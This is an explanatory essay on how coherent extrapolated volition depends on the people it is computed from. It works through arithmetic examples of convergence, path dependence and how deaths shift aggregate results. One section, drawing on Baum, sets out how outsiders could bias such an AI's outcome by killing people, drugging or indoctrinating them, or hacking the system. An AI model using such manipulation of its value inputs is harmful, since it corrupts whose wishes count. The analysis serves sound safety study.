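# How coherent extrapolated volition depends on the people it is computed from

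## What coherent extrapolated volition is and what it takes as input

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what to do with a superintelligent AI, one far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking. Its builders would have it work out what humanity would agree on wanting if people knew more, thought longer and were more the people they wish to be, and then act on the result, rather than give it a list of goals. The proposal comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the safety of advanced AI. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) describes the goal and many doubts about it, but leaves the engineering almost entirely open. Nobody has built such a system.

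Coherent extrapolated volition responds to the worry that any list of goals written today will contain mistakes, which a superintelligence could make permanent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on a wiki about AI to which Yudkowsky contributed, illustrates this with the ancient Greeks. If they had built a superintelligence, they would have told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. A modern programmer who types in "liberal democratic values" may be making the same kind of error without knowing it. The builders therefore need a procedure that could have corrected the Greeks and could also correct the builders themselves. The result then depends on who the machine examines and what is in their minds at the time.

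### Fred and the diamond

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. A friend who knows could tell Fred, open both boxes in front of him, destroy box A, hand him box B, or quietly move the diamond into box A. Simply handing over box A because Fred asked for it would hardly help him.

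The gap between the real Fred and the informed Fred is so small here that most people would not notice they had inferred anything. The gap is wider if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and the question is what the code of a safe superintelligence should look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and he would have to settle moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. If those years were replayed from the start, he would probably write a different program. Still, some of what Fred wants now already applies. For example, he would not want anyone to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he does not know what a solar system is.

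*Extrapolation* is the step that computes Fred's improved wishes from his present mind, and the result is his *extrapolated volition*. The input is either a complete readout of Fred's brain state or an approximate model of his mind, together with whatever the AI knows and Fred does not. Yudkowsky described the process between input and result as "something complicated", and he warned that a program could be called extrapolation even if it pictured Fred as a potted plant and decoded the waving of his leaves. When a reader pressed him, he described the ideal that the machine would approximate: somebody inserts new knowledge into your mind, has you think for a year, and watches what your opinions become after fifty years of growing up. He thought a coarser model might be enough if most individual details only added noise.

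Like CEV, *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) replaces what people choose now with an idealised target, but it objects that CEV requires solving the whole extrapolation problem before it can deliver anything.

### The conditions on the wish

"Knew more" is the diamond case. Supplying the fact changes the wish in a way that Fred himself would endorse at once.

"Thought faster" covers both extra time and extra brainpower. Suppose someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With another week of thought, they would find a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear, and they would prefer that.

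"Were more the people we wished we were" brings in second-order desires, which are desires about which desires to have. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people and must be stopped. An inspection of Fred's mind shows that the real reason is hatred. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If Fred is extrapolated with less hatred, he is horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. This step does much more than add information, because it gives Fred's wish to be free of hatred priority over the hatred itself. Arbital's account concedes that it is a further question which parts of a self ought to control which others.

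The clause "had grown up farther together" rules out extrapolating the person you would become in isolation. The machine has to model people influencing one another, partly because they do, and partly because Yudkowsky hoped that social forces would make people nicer. Baum (2020) doubted this in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that groups suffer from groupthink and favour their own members, and that much of the best moral philosophy came from people working largely alone. Either way, the clause makes each person's extrapolated volition depend on who else is included in the input. If Fred's extrapolated self has spent fifty simulated years among the others, removing one of them may slightly change his wishes and everyone else's.

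The AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly and no strong disagreement cancels them out. This agreement is called *coherence*. Yudkowsky stressed, in a remark preserved on a page of the forum LessWrong, that the word restricts the AI to the wishes that agree and does not promise that people's extrapolated wishes will agree. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips but agree on no pizza topping, in which case the AI should prevent the paperclip outcome and not interfere with the pizza. The AI would also consider people's wishes about the procedure itself. Before working out what Fred's volition favours, it would work out whether Fred wants a given desire included in it.

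In Arbital's shorter version of the individual conditions, people would know everything the AI knew, think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments, and know themselves perfectly, with better self-control or ability to change themselves. The list omits growing up together, so extrapolation looks more like an operation on one mind at a time.

Extrapolation will not always yield a clean result, and Yudkowsky offered three admittedly makeshift measures of how messy it gets. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute in advance. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you won't want the banana if you get it but will complain indignantly if you don't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person it came from. At short distance, they would readily agree with it. At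 medium distance, they would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious in retrospect. Yudkowsky placed Fred's change of heart about Steve at this distance. At long distance, they would find the wish incomprehensible.

The higher these measures are, the less weight a wish gets, and wishes for something to be done lose weight faster than wishes for something not to be done. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can grasp. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a decent reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If spread and muddle grow too large, the young AI should not guess. It should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself, or shut down.

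### A first version that may replace itself

Yudkowsky meant CEV as an *initial dynamic*, a first procedure that may replace itself with whatever it predicts people would want instead. That might be a better method of extrapolation, a constitution, or no such AI at all. The programmers then only need to get the initial dynamic right enough that its remaining flaws can be corrected according to humanity's extrapolated wishes.

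This is why he rejected the alternative of giving each person their own wish. People using a collective procedure can vote to replace it with individual wishes, but people with separate wishes can't rewrite the rules that hold between them, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent. He treated membership the same way. The starting set, or *extrapolation base*, is the billions of humans "as they exist today", and they can decide in the next round whether to admit chimpanzees.

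That offers some comfort, but the starting point still matters. Yudkowsky admitted that the programmers choose it, and that different acceptable starting points might settle into different final procedures. Baum goes further, arguing that designers cannot "let the AI figure it out" when it comes to who counts, because the way the process considers that question depends on how they set it up. In the United States and elsewhere, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Likewise, the people included at the start decide who is included later, so anyone wrongly left out has to rely on their good will.

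The later account is also far more cautious about when to try CEV. Arbital reserves it for a project that is extremely confident it can align an AI on very complicated targets, and suggests it for a second AI at the earliest. The first should be a "Task AGI", a general system that performs limited jobs, which its builders would use to escape immediate danger. The reasons are mostly technical. CEV requires an autonomous machine with an open-ended mission, its goal refers back to itself, and even "know more" depends on values that the machine would first have to learn. Arguments about CEV are therefore mostly about whether the builders specified the right thing, assuming the machine already does what they specified.

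### What fixes the answer

Baum, a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, treats CEV as a case of social choice, the business of deriving a group decision from individual views. Baum divides the design into standing (who counts), measurement (how one obtains each individual's values) and aggregation (how one combines them). For CEV it helps to cut measurement in two, because almost anyone can affect the state of a person's mind, while very few people can touch the rules for extrapolating from it. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, then went through the ways in which designers and outsiders could each bend the outcome. Sorted for CEV, they look roughly like this:

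| What fixes the answer | What it consists of | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|
| List of people | Everyone whose mind the procedure starts from | Kill people, or bring new ones into existence |
| State of each mind | Beliefs, desires and feelings at the time of the reading | Teach, persuade, indoctrinate or drug people |
| Extrapolation step | Rules that turn a present mind into improved wishes | Hack the system or influence its designers |
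| Aggregation step | Rules that combine many extrapolated volitions into one answer | Hack the system or influence its designers |

An outsider can change the list and the minds without going near the machine, which is not true of the two sets of rules. In Baum's opening example, the designers have told an AI to follow the values of everyone currently alive. A supporter of one ethical view kills the supporters of all the others, and the AI, working exactly as designed, identifies that view as the values of society. Baum gives no comparable way to change the aggregation rule. Once the designers have set it, changing it means breaking into the system or influencing the people who wrote it, and he counts both as tampering with the design. An attacker might also corrupt the record of the people without changing the people themselves. Current machine-learning systems misread inputs that an attacker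 has altered in the right way, and a system that has to recognise who exists and what they value might be vulnerable to the same attack.

Baum's paper describes possible attacks, not observed ones. He notes that few working systems of this kind exist and that they are used mainly for research. He also allows that CEV may resist some tampering with people's minds that would distort the results of a machine using their present values, because CEV extrapolates beyond what people currently think. Whether it would resist depends on what extrapolation can undo, which nobody has been able to test.

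The *sensitivity* of the procedure is how much its answer changes when the people or their minds change. *Robustness* is low sensitivity to the changes that ought not to count, rather than to all changes. A procedure that returned the same answer whoever lived on Earth would be stable, but its answer would have nothing to do with their wishes. With billions of people in the base, one person will rarely change the result. Yudkowsky imagined the machine relying on a statistical estimate, such as 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition. A majority that large can survive a lot of interference. Interference is more likely to change the answer where opinion is closely divided, or where it affects a whole group that thinks alike.

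### A hundred people and one proposal

The following example is a simplification made for this text, since Yudkowsky gave no formula. Suppose there are 100 people and one proposal, and extrapolation has already produced a number for each person. The number is positive if the person's extrapolated volition favours the proposal, negative if it opposes it, and further from zero the more they care. Sixty people weakly favour the proposal, at +0.1 each, ten strongly oppose it, at −1 each, and thirty are indifferent, at 0. The aggregation step adds the numbers, and the proposal passes if the total is above zero.

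60 × 0.1 + 10 × (−1) + 30 × 0 = 6 − 10 = −4

The proposal fails, although its supporters outnumber its opponents six to one. This example follows Yudkowsky's remark that coherence is not a majority vote, and that a strong, unmuddled preference in 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one in 60%. Arbital's account applies the same idea to animals. If most people would gain little from hurting them, a small group that strongly objects should be able to prevent it without seizing control of the procedure.

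The sum leaves out muddle, spread, extra caution about saying yes, and the influence of one person's extrapolation on another's. It also assumes that one person's −1 means the same as another's. Baum reads the 60-and-10 remark as a proposal to weigh strength of preference, and points out that this requires comparing strength between individuals. Some people hold sacred values that they refuse to trade against anything, so a machine trying to measure those values could find infinitely strong preferences that conflict. Within two days of writing, Yudkowsky also had second thoughts about his rules for coherence. He came to see them as features of a pleasant society to live in, which might or might not belong in the initial dynamic. Simple addition is therefore one plausible rule among many, but it lets anyone check how changing the people or their minds changes the result.

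### Learning a fact and taking a drug

Suppose the ten opponents object because they falsely believe that the proposal would poison a river. If they knew the truth, they would still dislike the plan, but only half as much, at −0.5 each. The total becomes 6 − 5 = +1 and the proposal passes. This is the right result, and the definition includes "knew more" to allow it. Now suppose that the river really is in danger and the proposal's backers secretly give the ten a drug that dulls their objection to −0.5 each. The total is again +1. Since addition gives the same result in both cases, the procedure has to distinguish them earlier, when it determines each person's number.

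Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a companion page on the ethics behind CEV, starts from two intuitions. People can learn more about what is right and change their minds for the better, but a pill that changes what you think is right does not change what is right. Someone offered a pill that makes murder seem fine should not conclude that murder will be fine once they have swallowed it. Arguments are harder to judge, and the page distinguishes valid ones from those that merely change our minds, with the extreme example of a rotating spiral pattern that hacks the viewer's brain. It leaves the line between them to standards that people would endorse on reflection. Baum thinks the designers must draw at least part of that line in advance, because teaching ethics and forced "re-education" both change people's values, and an AI cannot learn which to welcome by consulting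 values that one or the other has already shaped. He calls both manipulation, but moral philosophers usually keep that word for changing someone's beliefs or desires by means that bypass or exploit their judgement. This narrower sense is more useful for CEV.

A complete extrapolation would have supplied the fact about the river anyway, so if the ten learn it in ordinary life, their stated views move towards the answer that extrapolation would have reached. Real learning changes the result only where extrapolation would have been incomplete. The drug, by contrast, changes the mind that extrapolation starts from. On Arbital's theory, what a person means by "right" stays tied to the mind they had when they said it, so the drugged self wants something other than what is right. That is a respectable position in ethics, but it doesn't settle which mind a machine should read. If the machine reads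 the mind after the drug, −0.5 goes into the sum unless extrapolation undoes the damage or the rules specify an earlier record.

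## Whether different starting points lead to the same extrapolated wishes

The drug in that example matters only if it changes the ten opponents' extrapolated wishes. If the extra knowledge and years of thought would remove its effect, the opponents would reach the same wishes about the river with or without the drug, and a machine that read their drugged minds would still compute the right answer. *Convergence* means that different starting minds reach the same extrapolated wishes, and it would protect CEV against deaths as well as drugs. If all 100 people would end up wanting the same thing, the machine could start from ninety of them, or from one, and the proposal would pass or fail just as before. Nobody could change the answer by killing people, though doing so would still be murder.

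People's extrapolated wishes are the same only if they want the same outcome for the world. Two people who each want the last loaf for themselves have wishes of the same form, but those wishes conflict. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill's essay on how likely humanity is to reach a very good future, points out that people mind their own starvation much more than starvation in general. Extrapolation would have to overcome that partiality before everyone's wishes could match.

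### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong claim is that extrapolation produces the same set of wishes from every living person. The weak claim is that some wishes appear in every living person's set, although the rest may differ.

If the strong claim is true, any group of living people gives X, however small the group, provided its members still reach X with fewer others to grow up alongside. Deaths would then not change the result. But the claim is about people as they are now, so it doesn't cover people whose minds have been altered. Anyone who thinks indoctrination is harmless to CEV must also claim that the indoctrinated versions of those people would reach X. The weak claim protects much less, because it covers only the wishes in the shared set. For example, if nobody alive wants a machine to turn them into paperclips, the survivors of a massacre won't want it either.

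Yudkowsky did not hold the strong claim. He expected CEV to find any chain of moral logic that would convince every human who heard it with an open mind, but he thought it quite unlikely that a grand unifying theory of morality existed. People would have to decide much of the answer rather than discover it. Where the future depends on decisions humanity has not yet made, the machine should leave the options open and wait. He guessed that extrapolated wishes would converge most reliably where the need was most obvious, which might be enough for what he called "emergency first aid". CEV can therefore be useful even if only the weak claim is true, but something close to the strong claim must hold for its result not to depend on who is in the extrapolation base.

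### The case for convergence

An optimist can argue that people disagree because they have their facts wrong, reason badly, or act on impulses they would disown, and that extrapolation corrects all of this. On this view, some hostility may survive, but hatreds have different targets and cancel out, while benevolent wishes agree and add up.

The point about facts is partly right. Forethought grants that much apparent moral disagreement is about what will happen. Two people might disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. Extrapolation would remove such disputes, as it removed the false belief about the river.

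Better knowledge and greater power could also expose disagreements that nobody notices today. Hedonists think a good life is a pleasant one, while others think it is one in which you get what you want. Both groups favour good health because it helps with either. Given the technology to pursue each ideal to its limit, hedonists might aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, which the other group would regard as a poor life. Some of today's agreement also comes from social pressure. Forethought's example is the Mormon Church, whose president received a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Present agreement is therefore weak evidence about where people would end up after long reflection without that pressure.

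In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that all disagreement comes down to misunderstanding, and they cite Yudkowsky's proposal when describing that idea. In their view, societies contain conflicts that argument can't resolve, and survive because they have ways of managing those conflicts. This criticism is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, whose machine acts only where extrapolated wishes agree, but it is a fair challenge to anyone who expects those wishes to converge. Still, how societies function now doesn't show what their members would want after fifty simulated years.

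Better reasoning might bring people's wishes closer together if they disagree because humans are bad at moral philosophy. Forethought quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. A superintelligence could point out mistakes that people would recognise at once. But some differences between careful thinkers don't come from mistakes. When two of your convictions conflict, you have to give one up, and logic doesn't determine which. You also have to decide how much an elegant theory should count against a strong intuition, and how far you are willing to move from your present views. Forethought calls these choices *free parameters*, and the values themselves contain more of them. Even if two people both became classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, they would still have to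 agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently.

This argument is strongest if there are no moral facts independent of what people think. If such facts exist, good reasoners are more likely to converge on them. But Forethought warns that the true morality might strike most people as weird or alien, so they could come to believe it and still not care. Agreement about morality would then do little for CEV, because CEV computes what people want, and converging beliefs help only if people's wishes converge too.

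Fred is a convenient example of someone with an impulse he would disown, because he already believes that hatred never justifies killing. Heroin addiction is another convenient case. In the discussion under Stuart Armstrong's *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, a forum post by a critic of the proposal, one participant suggested two tests for discarding a desire: whether an earlier version of the person would have wanted it gone, and whether the person would be glad afterwards to have lost it. The participant admitted that there is no sharp line between heroin and, say, sex. The second test could also count in favor of discarding compassion, since a man who had lost his might be glad to be rid of it.

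If a man is proud of his hatred and wishes he had the nerve to act on it, making him more the person he wishes he were makes him worse. Yudkowsky suspected that most people do want to be kinder, but he called his own reasoning about this "worthless" and took seriously the possibility that only 20% of humanity would end up caring about niceness. The other 80% might then approve a rule that lets anyone with computing power do anything with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. He also saw that the wish to be better can make outcomes diverge, though it sometimes makes a person easier to predict. Someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer, but someone who hasn't decided what kind of person to become carries that uncertainty into a huge number of later choices.

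The claim that hatreds cancel can be checked with the hundred people. Split them into two groups of fifty, and suppose each person wants the other group punished, at +1, and opposes punishing their own, at −1. Each proposal to punish totals 50 − 50 = 0 and fails, while a proposal for clean water gets +100. So far the optimist is right. But if the groups number ninety and ten, and the ninety feel only half as strongly, the proposal to punish the ten totals

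90 × 0.5 + 10 × (−1) = 45 − 10 = +35

and passes. Yudkowsky's rule that the machine should be slower to say yes than no would raise the bar, but he never said by how much. Hatreds cancel only when the sides are reasonably balanced, so this part of the case for convergence relies on the very thing that an attacker would try to change.

Benevolent wishes can also conflict. A missionary who wants to convert the neighbours may sincerely want to save them from hell. Yudkowsky imagined unusually cautious al-Qaeda programmers who build a CEV for all humanity and want it to extrapolate far enough for everyone to accept Islam. He did not expect extrapolation to have that result. Both sides can favour extrapolation because each expects it to change the other's mind. A commenter on Armstrong's post mocked this attitude as the belief that people who reject one's ideology must have had a deprived childhood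 or failed to do the maths, and that CEV will cure them.

### The case against

Armstrong argued that the more you extrapolate people, the harder it gets to find coherence. The ideologies of a fundamentalist Christian, a total utilitarian, a strong Marxist and an extreme libertarian predict very little about whether they are rude or polite, but more about how they vote and which charities they support. If you asked each to redesign the universe, ideology would be the best predictor of the answer, and one person's paradise would nearly always be hell for the rest. CEV has to answer questions like this last one, and its condition that we "were more the people we wished we were" moves people towards the ideals on which they differ most. Armstrong would rather combine people's volitions first and then extrapolate the combination.

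One reply, apparently from Yudkowsky, was that the machine should give a person its own predictions of what each course of action would lead to, rather than tell a fundamentalist that God doesn't exist and model the distress that follows. Grand ideals would then matter only as far as they applied to concrete situations that people might live in. He conceded that he had not formulated this at the time of the original proposal and was still unsure how to balance people's spoken decisions against their urges. The reply works well for ideals that nobody has tried, since a Marxist who saw daily life in his utopia might stop wanting it. It works less well if two people foresee the same life in full detail and only one of them likes it.

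Another participant thought that people with different values could compromise. Forethought describes one such compromise, in which most people want a comfortable, familiar utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, which would give both nearly everything they want. This might be an excellent outcome, but it would depend just as much on who takes part. If somebody killed the utilitarians beforehand, the compromise would no longer set aside those galaxies for what they wanted.

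Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres must still be close together, but if they each walk 100 miles, a slight difference in direction can leave them very far apart. Humanity has done little moral reflection so far, so we may still be in the first ten metres. Future people could also diverge by redesigning their own minds or taking advice from AI systems with different training and personalities. People's present closeness therefore proves little, but the comparison doesn't show that they will diverge. Reflection may be more like walking downhill into a valley, where a longer walk would bring people together, or at least those who started on the same side of the ridge.

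*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, another forum post, doubts that there is anything definite to extrapolate. A forager who wants to kill a lot of animals and impress his clan might, in other circumstances, have become a vegetarian mathematician. On this view, each set of values is what the man wants given his circumstances, and there is no further set that he "really" wants. One reader replied that depending on circumstances is not the same as being chaotic, and that it only gives the machine a harder problem with more cases to work through. Another pointed out that the extrapolated self is supposed to advise the earlier one, much as you might recommend a film you have no desire to watch again to someone who hasn't seen it. These are good replies to the charge that extrapolated volition is meaningless, but they give no reason to think that the forager and the mathematician would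 give the same advice.

Moral philosophers had a version of this argument before anyone proposed CEV. According to full-information accounts, what is good for you is what you would want for yourself if you knew everything relevant. David Sobel and Connie Rosati attacked such accounts in the 1990s. One difficulty is that you may have to live some lives to know what they are like, and living one can spoil your ability to appreciate another. After years of fame, for example, you may no longer be able to feel how contented a person can be in a village where nobody is famous. This leads to *path dependence*, where the order or manner of reflection affects where it ends. Another difficulty is that someone who had absorbed all this experience might be so unlike you that it is unclear why their preferences should settle what is good for you.

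In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the more general view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. This had been roughly his best guess about ethics, but he raised three objections to it. The view risks being circular if you have to know which values are good before you can say which conditions are ideal. It is indeterminate if several reasonable ways of idealising you give different results and nothing about you determines which to use. It is also passive, because you wait to discover what you would become, whereas Carlsmith thinks you have to create yourself, often here and now.

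In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith concludes that idealised values can't serve as a privileged and authoritative standard without certain strong empirical assumptions. Convergence would be one such assumption, because if every reasonable idealisation gave the same result, it would hardly matter which one you chose. CEV is meant to avoid this choice by using Fred's own wishes about how to extrapolate his volition. But Fred might choose a different method in a different state of mind or after a different amount of thought.

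### Two endpoints and a boundary

Suppose each person's view on some question is a number x between 0 and 1, and each round of reflection replaces x with 3x² − 2x³. Views that start below 0.5 move toward 0, and views that start above it move toward 1. Nobody has measured such a boundary in a human mind, and real moral views don't fit on a line, but this is about the simplest case in which reflection makes some people's views converge but not everyone's.

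Somebody pushes a person from 0.10 to 0.40, a change large enough for friends to notice. Reflection then takes the person to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and on towards 0, where they were already heading. Another person gets a push from 0.48 to 0.52, too small for anyone to notice. Without it they would have ended at 0, but with it they go to 0.53, 0.54, 0.57, 0.60 and eventually 1. The first push was more than seven times as large and had no effect on the extrapolated wish, while the second reversed it. Predicting how a change to someone's mind will affect their extrapolated wish therefore requires knowing how close they were to a boundary as well as the size of the change.

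The same is true of groups. Suppose 45 people start at 0.90, 45 at 0.10 and ten at 0.48. Each person who ends at 1 counts as +1, and each who ends at 0 counts as −1. The total is 45 − 55 = −10, so the proposal fails. A propaganda campaign that moves all 45 people at 0.10 to 0.40 leaves the total at −10, but moving the other ten from 0.48 to 0.52 changes it to 55 − 45 = +10, and the proposal passes.

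Hearing arguments one at a time creates path dependence. Take someone at 0.48 who will hear one argument that moves them up by 0.05 and another that moves them down by 0.05, with two rounds of reflection in between. If the upward argument comes first, they go to 0.53, rise to 0.57 through reflection, drop to 0.52 and end at 1. If the downward argument comes first, they go to 0.43, fall to 0.35 through reflection, rise to 0.40 and end at 0, despite having heard the same arguments. A machine told to let people consider all the arguments would still need an order in which to present them, or some way to combine the results of different orders.

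CEV partly remedies this by giving less weight to wishes the machine can't predict. Suppose the machine treats anyone who starts between 0.45 and 0.55 as undecided and counts them as 0. A push from 0.48 to 0.52 then has no effect, but a push from 0.44 to 0.46 changes a −1 into a 0. There are now two boundaries, and crossing either one changes the person's number by 1 instead of 2. Reducing the weight gradually would smooth out these jumps. But the machine would need a rough estimate of where the original boundary lies, and it would discount people who might have held their considered views firmly once they reached them.

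### Whether several good endpoints would be enough

Yudkowsky was willing to accept more than one endpoint. If the programmers' choice of starting definition affected the final procedure, CEV could extrapolate what humane philosophers would think of the possibilities and see whether one was obviously best. If several remained, each best by its own criterion, he was content "as long as we end up in a Nice Place to Live". He accepted that an accident as small as a bird chirping at the programmers' window could decide between them. The same reasoning would apply to the starting minds, where a small difference that tipped the result from one good future to another would be no catastrophe.

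Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, similarly thinks we should be happy about many possible futures, even though people in many of them would see the others as huge missed opportunities. He also thinks some arbitrariness in choosing between them is unavoidable. A reader of *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* argued that humans could probably design a utopia for dogs that departed from what dogs now want, such as being top of the pack, and the dogs wouldn't complain once they were in it. There may likewise be endless stable utopias in which humans would be content. Another reader warned against confusing a future people would not complain about afterwards with one they would willingly choose.

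Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought think that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of what is possible, so even a small remaining disagreement between two moral views could mean that each side's ideal is worth little by the other's standard. If each view listed its improvements to the world in order of priority, both would start with curing the easy diseases and ending extreme poverty, and they might agree for a very long time. Eventually the lists would diverge, and a choice that leads to a near-best future on one view would rule out a near-best future on the other.

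How much is lost depends on what people want. Someone who wants everyone to be safe, free and reasonably happy might be satisfied with either endpoint. But someone who wants the universe to contain as much as possible of one kind of experience may find a pleasant future that fills the galaxies with something else hardly better than an empty one, and would care a great deal about which side of 0.5 people start on.

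## What happens to the answer when people die

If people's extrapolated wishes differ even a little, the answer depends on whose minds the machine reads. Well over 100,000 people die each day. Under the standard proposal, someone who dies the night before the reading has no say in the result, though they would have had as much say as anyone else if the reading had taken place a day earlier.

### Why the proposal starts from the living

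Arbital defends this choice mostly on the grounds that people could agree on it. Suppose Alice and Bob expect their extrapolated volitions to differ. Alice will struggle to persuade Carol and Dennis that the machine should follow hers, because they have no reason to think it is closer to their own than Bob's is. Extrapolating everyone is the obvious option for all four to settle on. Game theorists call this a *Schelling point*, an option people choose because each expects the others to choose it too. "The people who are still alive" is a simple group to settle on in the same way, and it includes everyone who could now support the project, object to it or fight over it.

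The living can also add others to the group later, whereas a group that starts too large may be hard to shrink. If the programmers mistakenly included all mammals, the animals' extrapolated volitions would help decide whether to remove them. In Arbital's example, the animals outvote the humans and choose to become god-emperors who rule over other, suffering animals. But Arbital concedes that the same caution would justify a much smaller group. The people who build the machine could extrapolate only themselves and let the result decide whether to add the other eight billion people. The main reason to rule this out is that those eight billion would have good cause to be angry.

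Arbital leaves out Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction and died in 1964, and I. J. Good, a mathematician who wrote in the 1960s about machines more intelligent than people and died in 2009. It grants that Good contributed to the project in a sense, and that dead humans are less likely to have alien wishes than animals or extraterrestrials are. But it excludes both men because Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". If a supermajority of extrapolated volitions thinks it fair to include him, the machine can do so afterwards.

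Very young children and isolated tribes who have never heard of AI can't rebuke anyone either, and nor can cryonics patients, whose bodies or brains were frozen at death in the hope that future medicine could revive them. Arbital includes all of these people, although the patients count only if someone could actually revive them. Its reasons are that ignoring powerless living people seems nastier than ignoring powerless dead ones, that these people will be around in the future the machine shapes, that their relatives might take offence, and that exceptions would complicate the line. But a widow might also take offence on her dead husband's behalf, and including cryonics patients complicates the line too. If two people die on the same day and only one is frozen, whether that person counts depends on technology that doesn't exist yet.

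If an infant is among the people to be extrapolated, it is still unclear what the machine should base the extrapolation on. Yudkowsky pointed out that a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human. That plan is in its genes and its parents' heads, so an infant extrapolated purely from its own psychology might turn into something very strange. People with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease pose a similar problem, because their present minds may no longer contain the wish to be rescued, as others would understand rescue. He suggested that humanity's extrapolated wishes might require such minds to grow into a satisfactory starting state first. Someone with advanced Alzheimer's may therefore be included even though the disease has already removed much of what their death would remove from the input.

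A reader commenting on Arbital's account argues that none of these lines is obvious enough to end the argument. Old-fashioned Dennis might want equal weight for every human who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, might want weight for future generations. That is true, but Dennis's rule would be much harder to carry out, because around 100 billion people have died and nearly all of them left no record of what they thought.

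A more serious objection is that the line is morally arbitrary. If a woman is killed by a bus the night before the reading, or a baby is born an hour after it, nothing about either of them makes their wishes matter less than their neighbours'. The usual reply is that the living have wishes about the recently dead and the soon-to-be-born, and that those wishes are included. This partly answers the objection, but it makes the woman's influence depend on whether other people care about her. Fixing a date for the list would make clear who counts, but any date would be just as arbitrary. Still, the line can be unfair to the people just outside it without changing the result. Whether deaths change the result depends on how many people die and, much more, on which people.

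### Fifty deaths or five

Go back to the original hundred people: sixty weak supporters, ten strong opponents and thirty who don't care, with a total of −4. Suppose an epidemic kills exactly half of each group:

30 × 0.1 + 5 × (−1) + 15 × 0 = 3 − 5 = −2

The proposal still fails. Now suppose instead that the ten opponents live beside the river, and a flood drowns five of them and nobody else:

60 × 0.1 + 5 × (−1) + 30 × 0 = 6 − 5 = +1

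The proposal passes because five deaths reversed the answer, although fifty deaths did not change it. The five died in a flood that had nothing to do with the proposal, but the sum would be the same if one of the proposal's backers had murdered them.

More generally, if a fraction *a* of the supporters and a fraction *b* of the opponents survive, the total is 6*a* − 10*b*, and the proposal passes when *b* is less than 0.6 times *a*. The result depends on the ratio of the two survival rates, not on the overall death toll. If half the supporters and a quarter of the opponents survive, the total is 3 − 2.5 = +0.5 and the proposal passes. If 2% of each group survived, in a population large enough for that to be possible, it would fail as before.

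Even the death of half of each group could change the answer if the machine required a fixed amount of total support. A proposal for clean water that everyone backs at +1 scores 100 before the epidemic and 50 after it, so it would then fail if the threshold were 60. Yudkowsky wrote that coherence increases as more humans actively agree, which someone could read as referring to total support. A sensible builder would use the average support per person instead, since the survivors need clean water just as much as before.

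### How many random survivors are enough

If fifty of the hundred people die at random, the survivors include five opponents on average, but there may be eight or only two. The proposal wrongly passes about 12% of the time.

This problem shrinks quickly in larger populations. Suppose a group makes up a share *p* of humanity, and *n* people survive at random. The group's share among the survivors then has a standard deviation, roughly its typical distance from *p*, of

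√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a group makes up 10% of humanity and a million people survive, its share of the survivors has a standard deviation of √(0.09 / 1,000,000) = 0.0003, or 0.03 percentage points, so the share would almost certainly be between 9.9% and 10.1%. With 100 survivors, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points, and a share of 6% or 14% would not be unusual.

If eight billion people divided 60–30–10 on the proposal, as the hundred people do, and only 100 random people survived, the proposal would pass wrongly about one time in ten. With 1,000 survivors, the chance is well under one in a thousand, and with a million it is practically zero. On questions like this one, a disaster could kill more than 99.9% of humanity at random without changing what the machine does, provided the survivors would still reach the same wishes with fewer people to grow up alongside.

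Yudkowsky's machine is meant to find "a population volition", and he guessed that people would want it to choose something good enough across the range of possibilities for the "statistical aggregate of humankind". He wanted his own choices to play a part in the result but suspected that this was unnecessary. If he was right, a large random sample of humanity would serve nearly as well as the whole.

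Small groups are the exception. Suppose each person on Earth has one chance in a thousand of surviving. About eight million people live, which is plenty for measuring the share of any large group. But the chance that every member of a group of 1,000 dies is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so the group vanishes entirely about 37% of the time. A group of 10,000 would do so less than once in 20,000 times.

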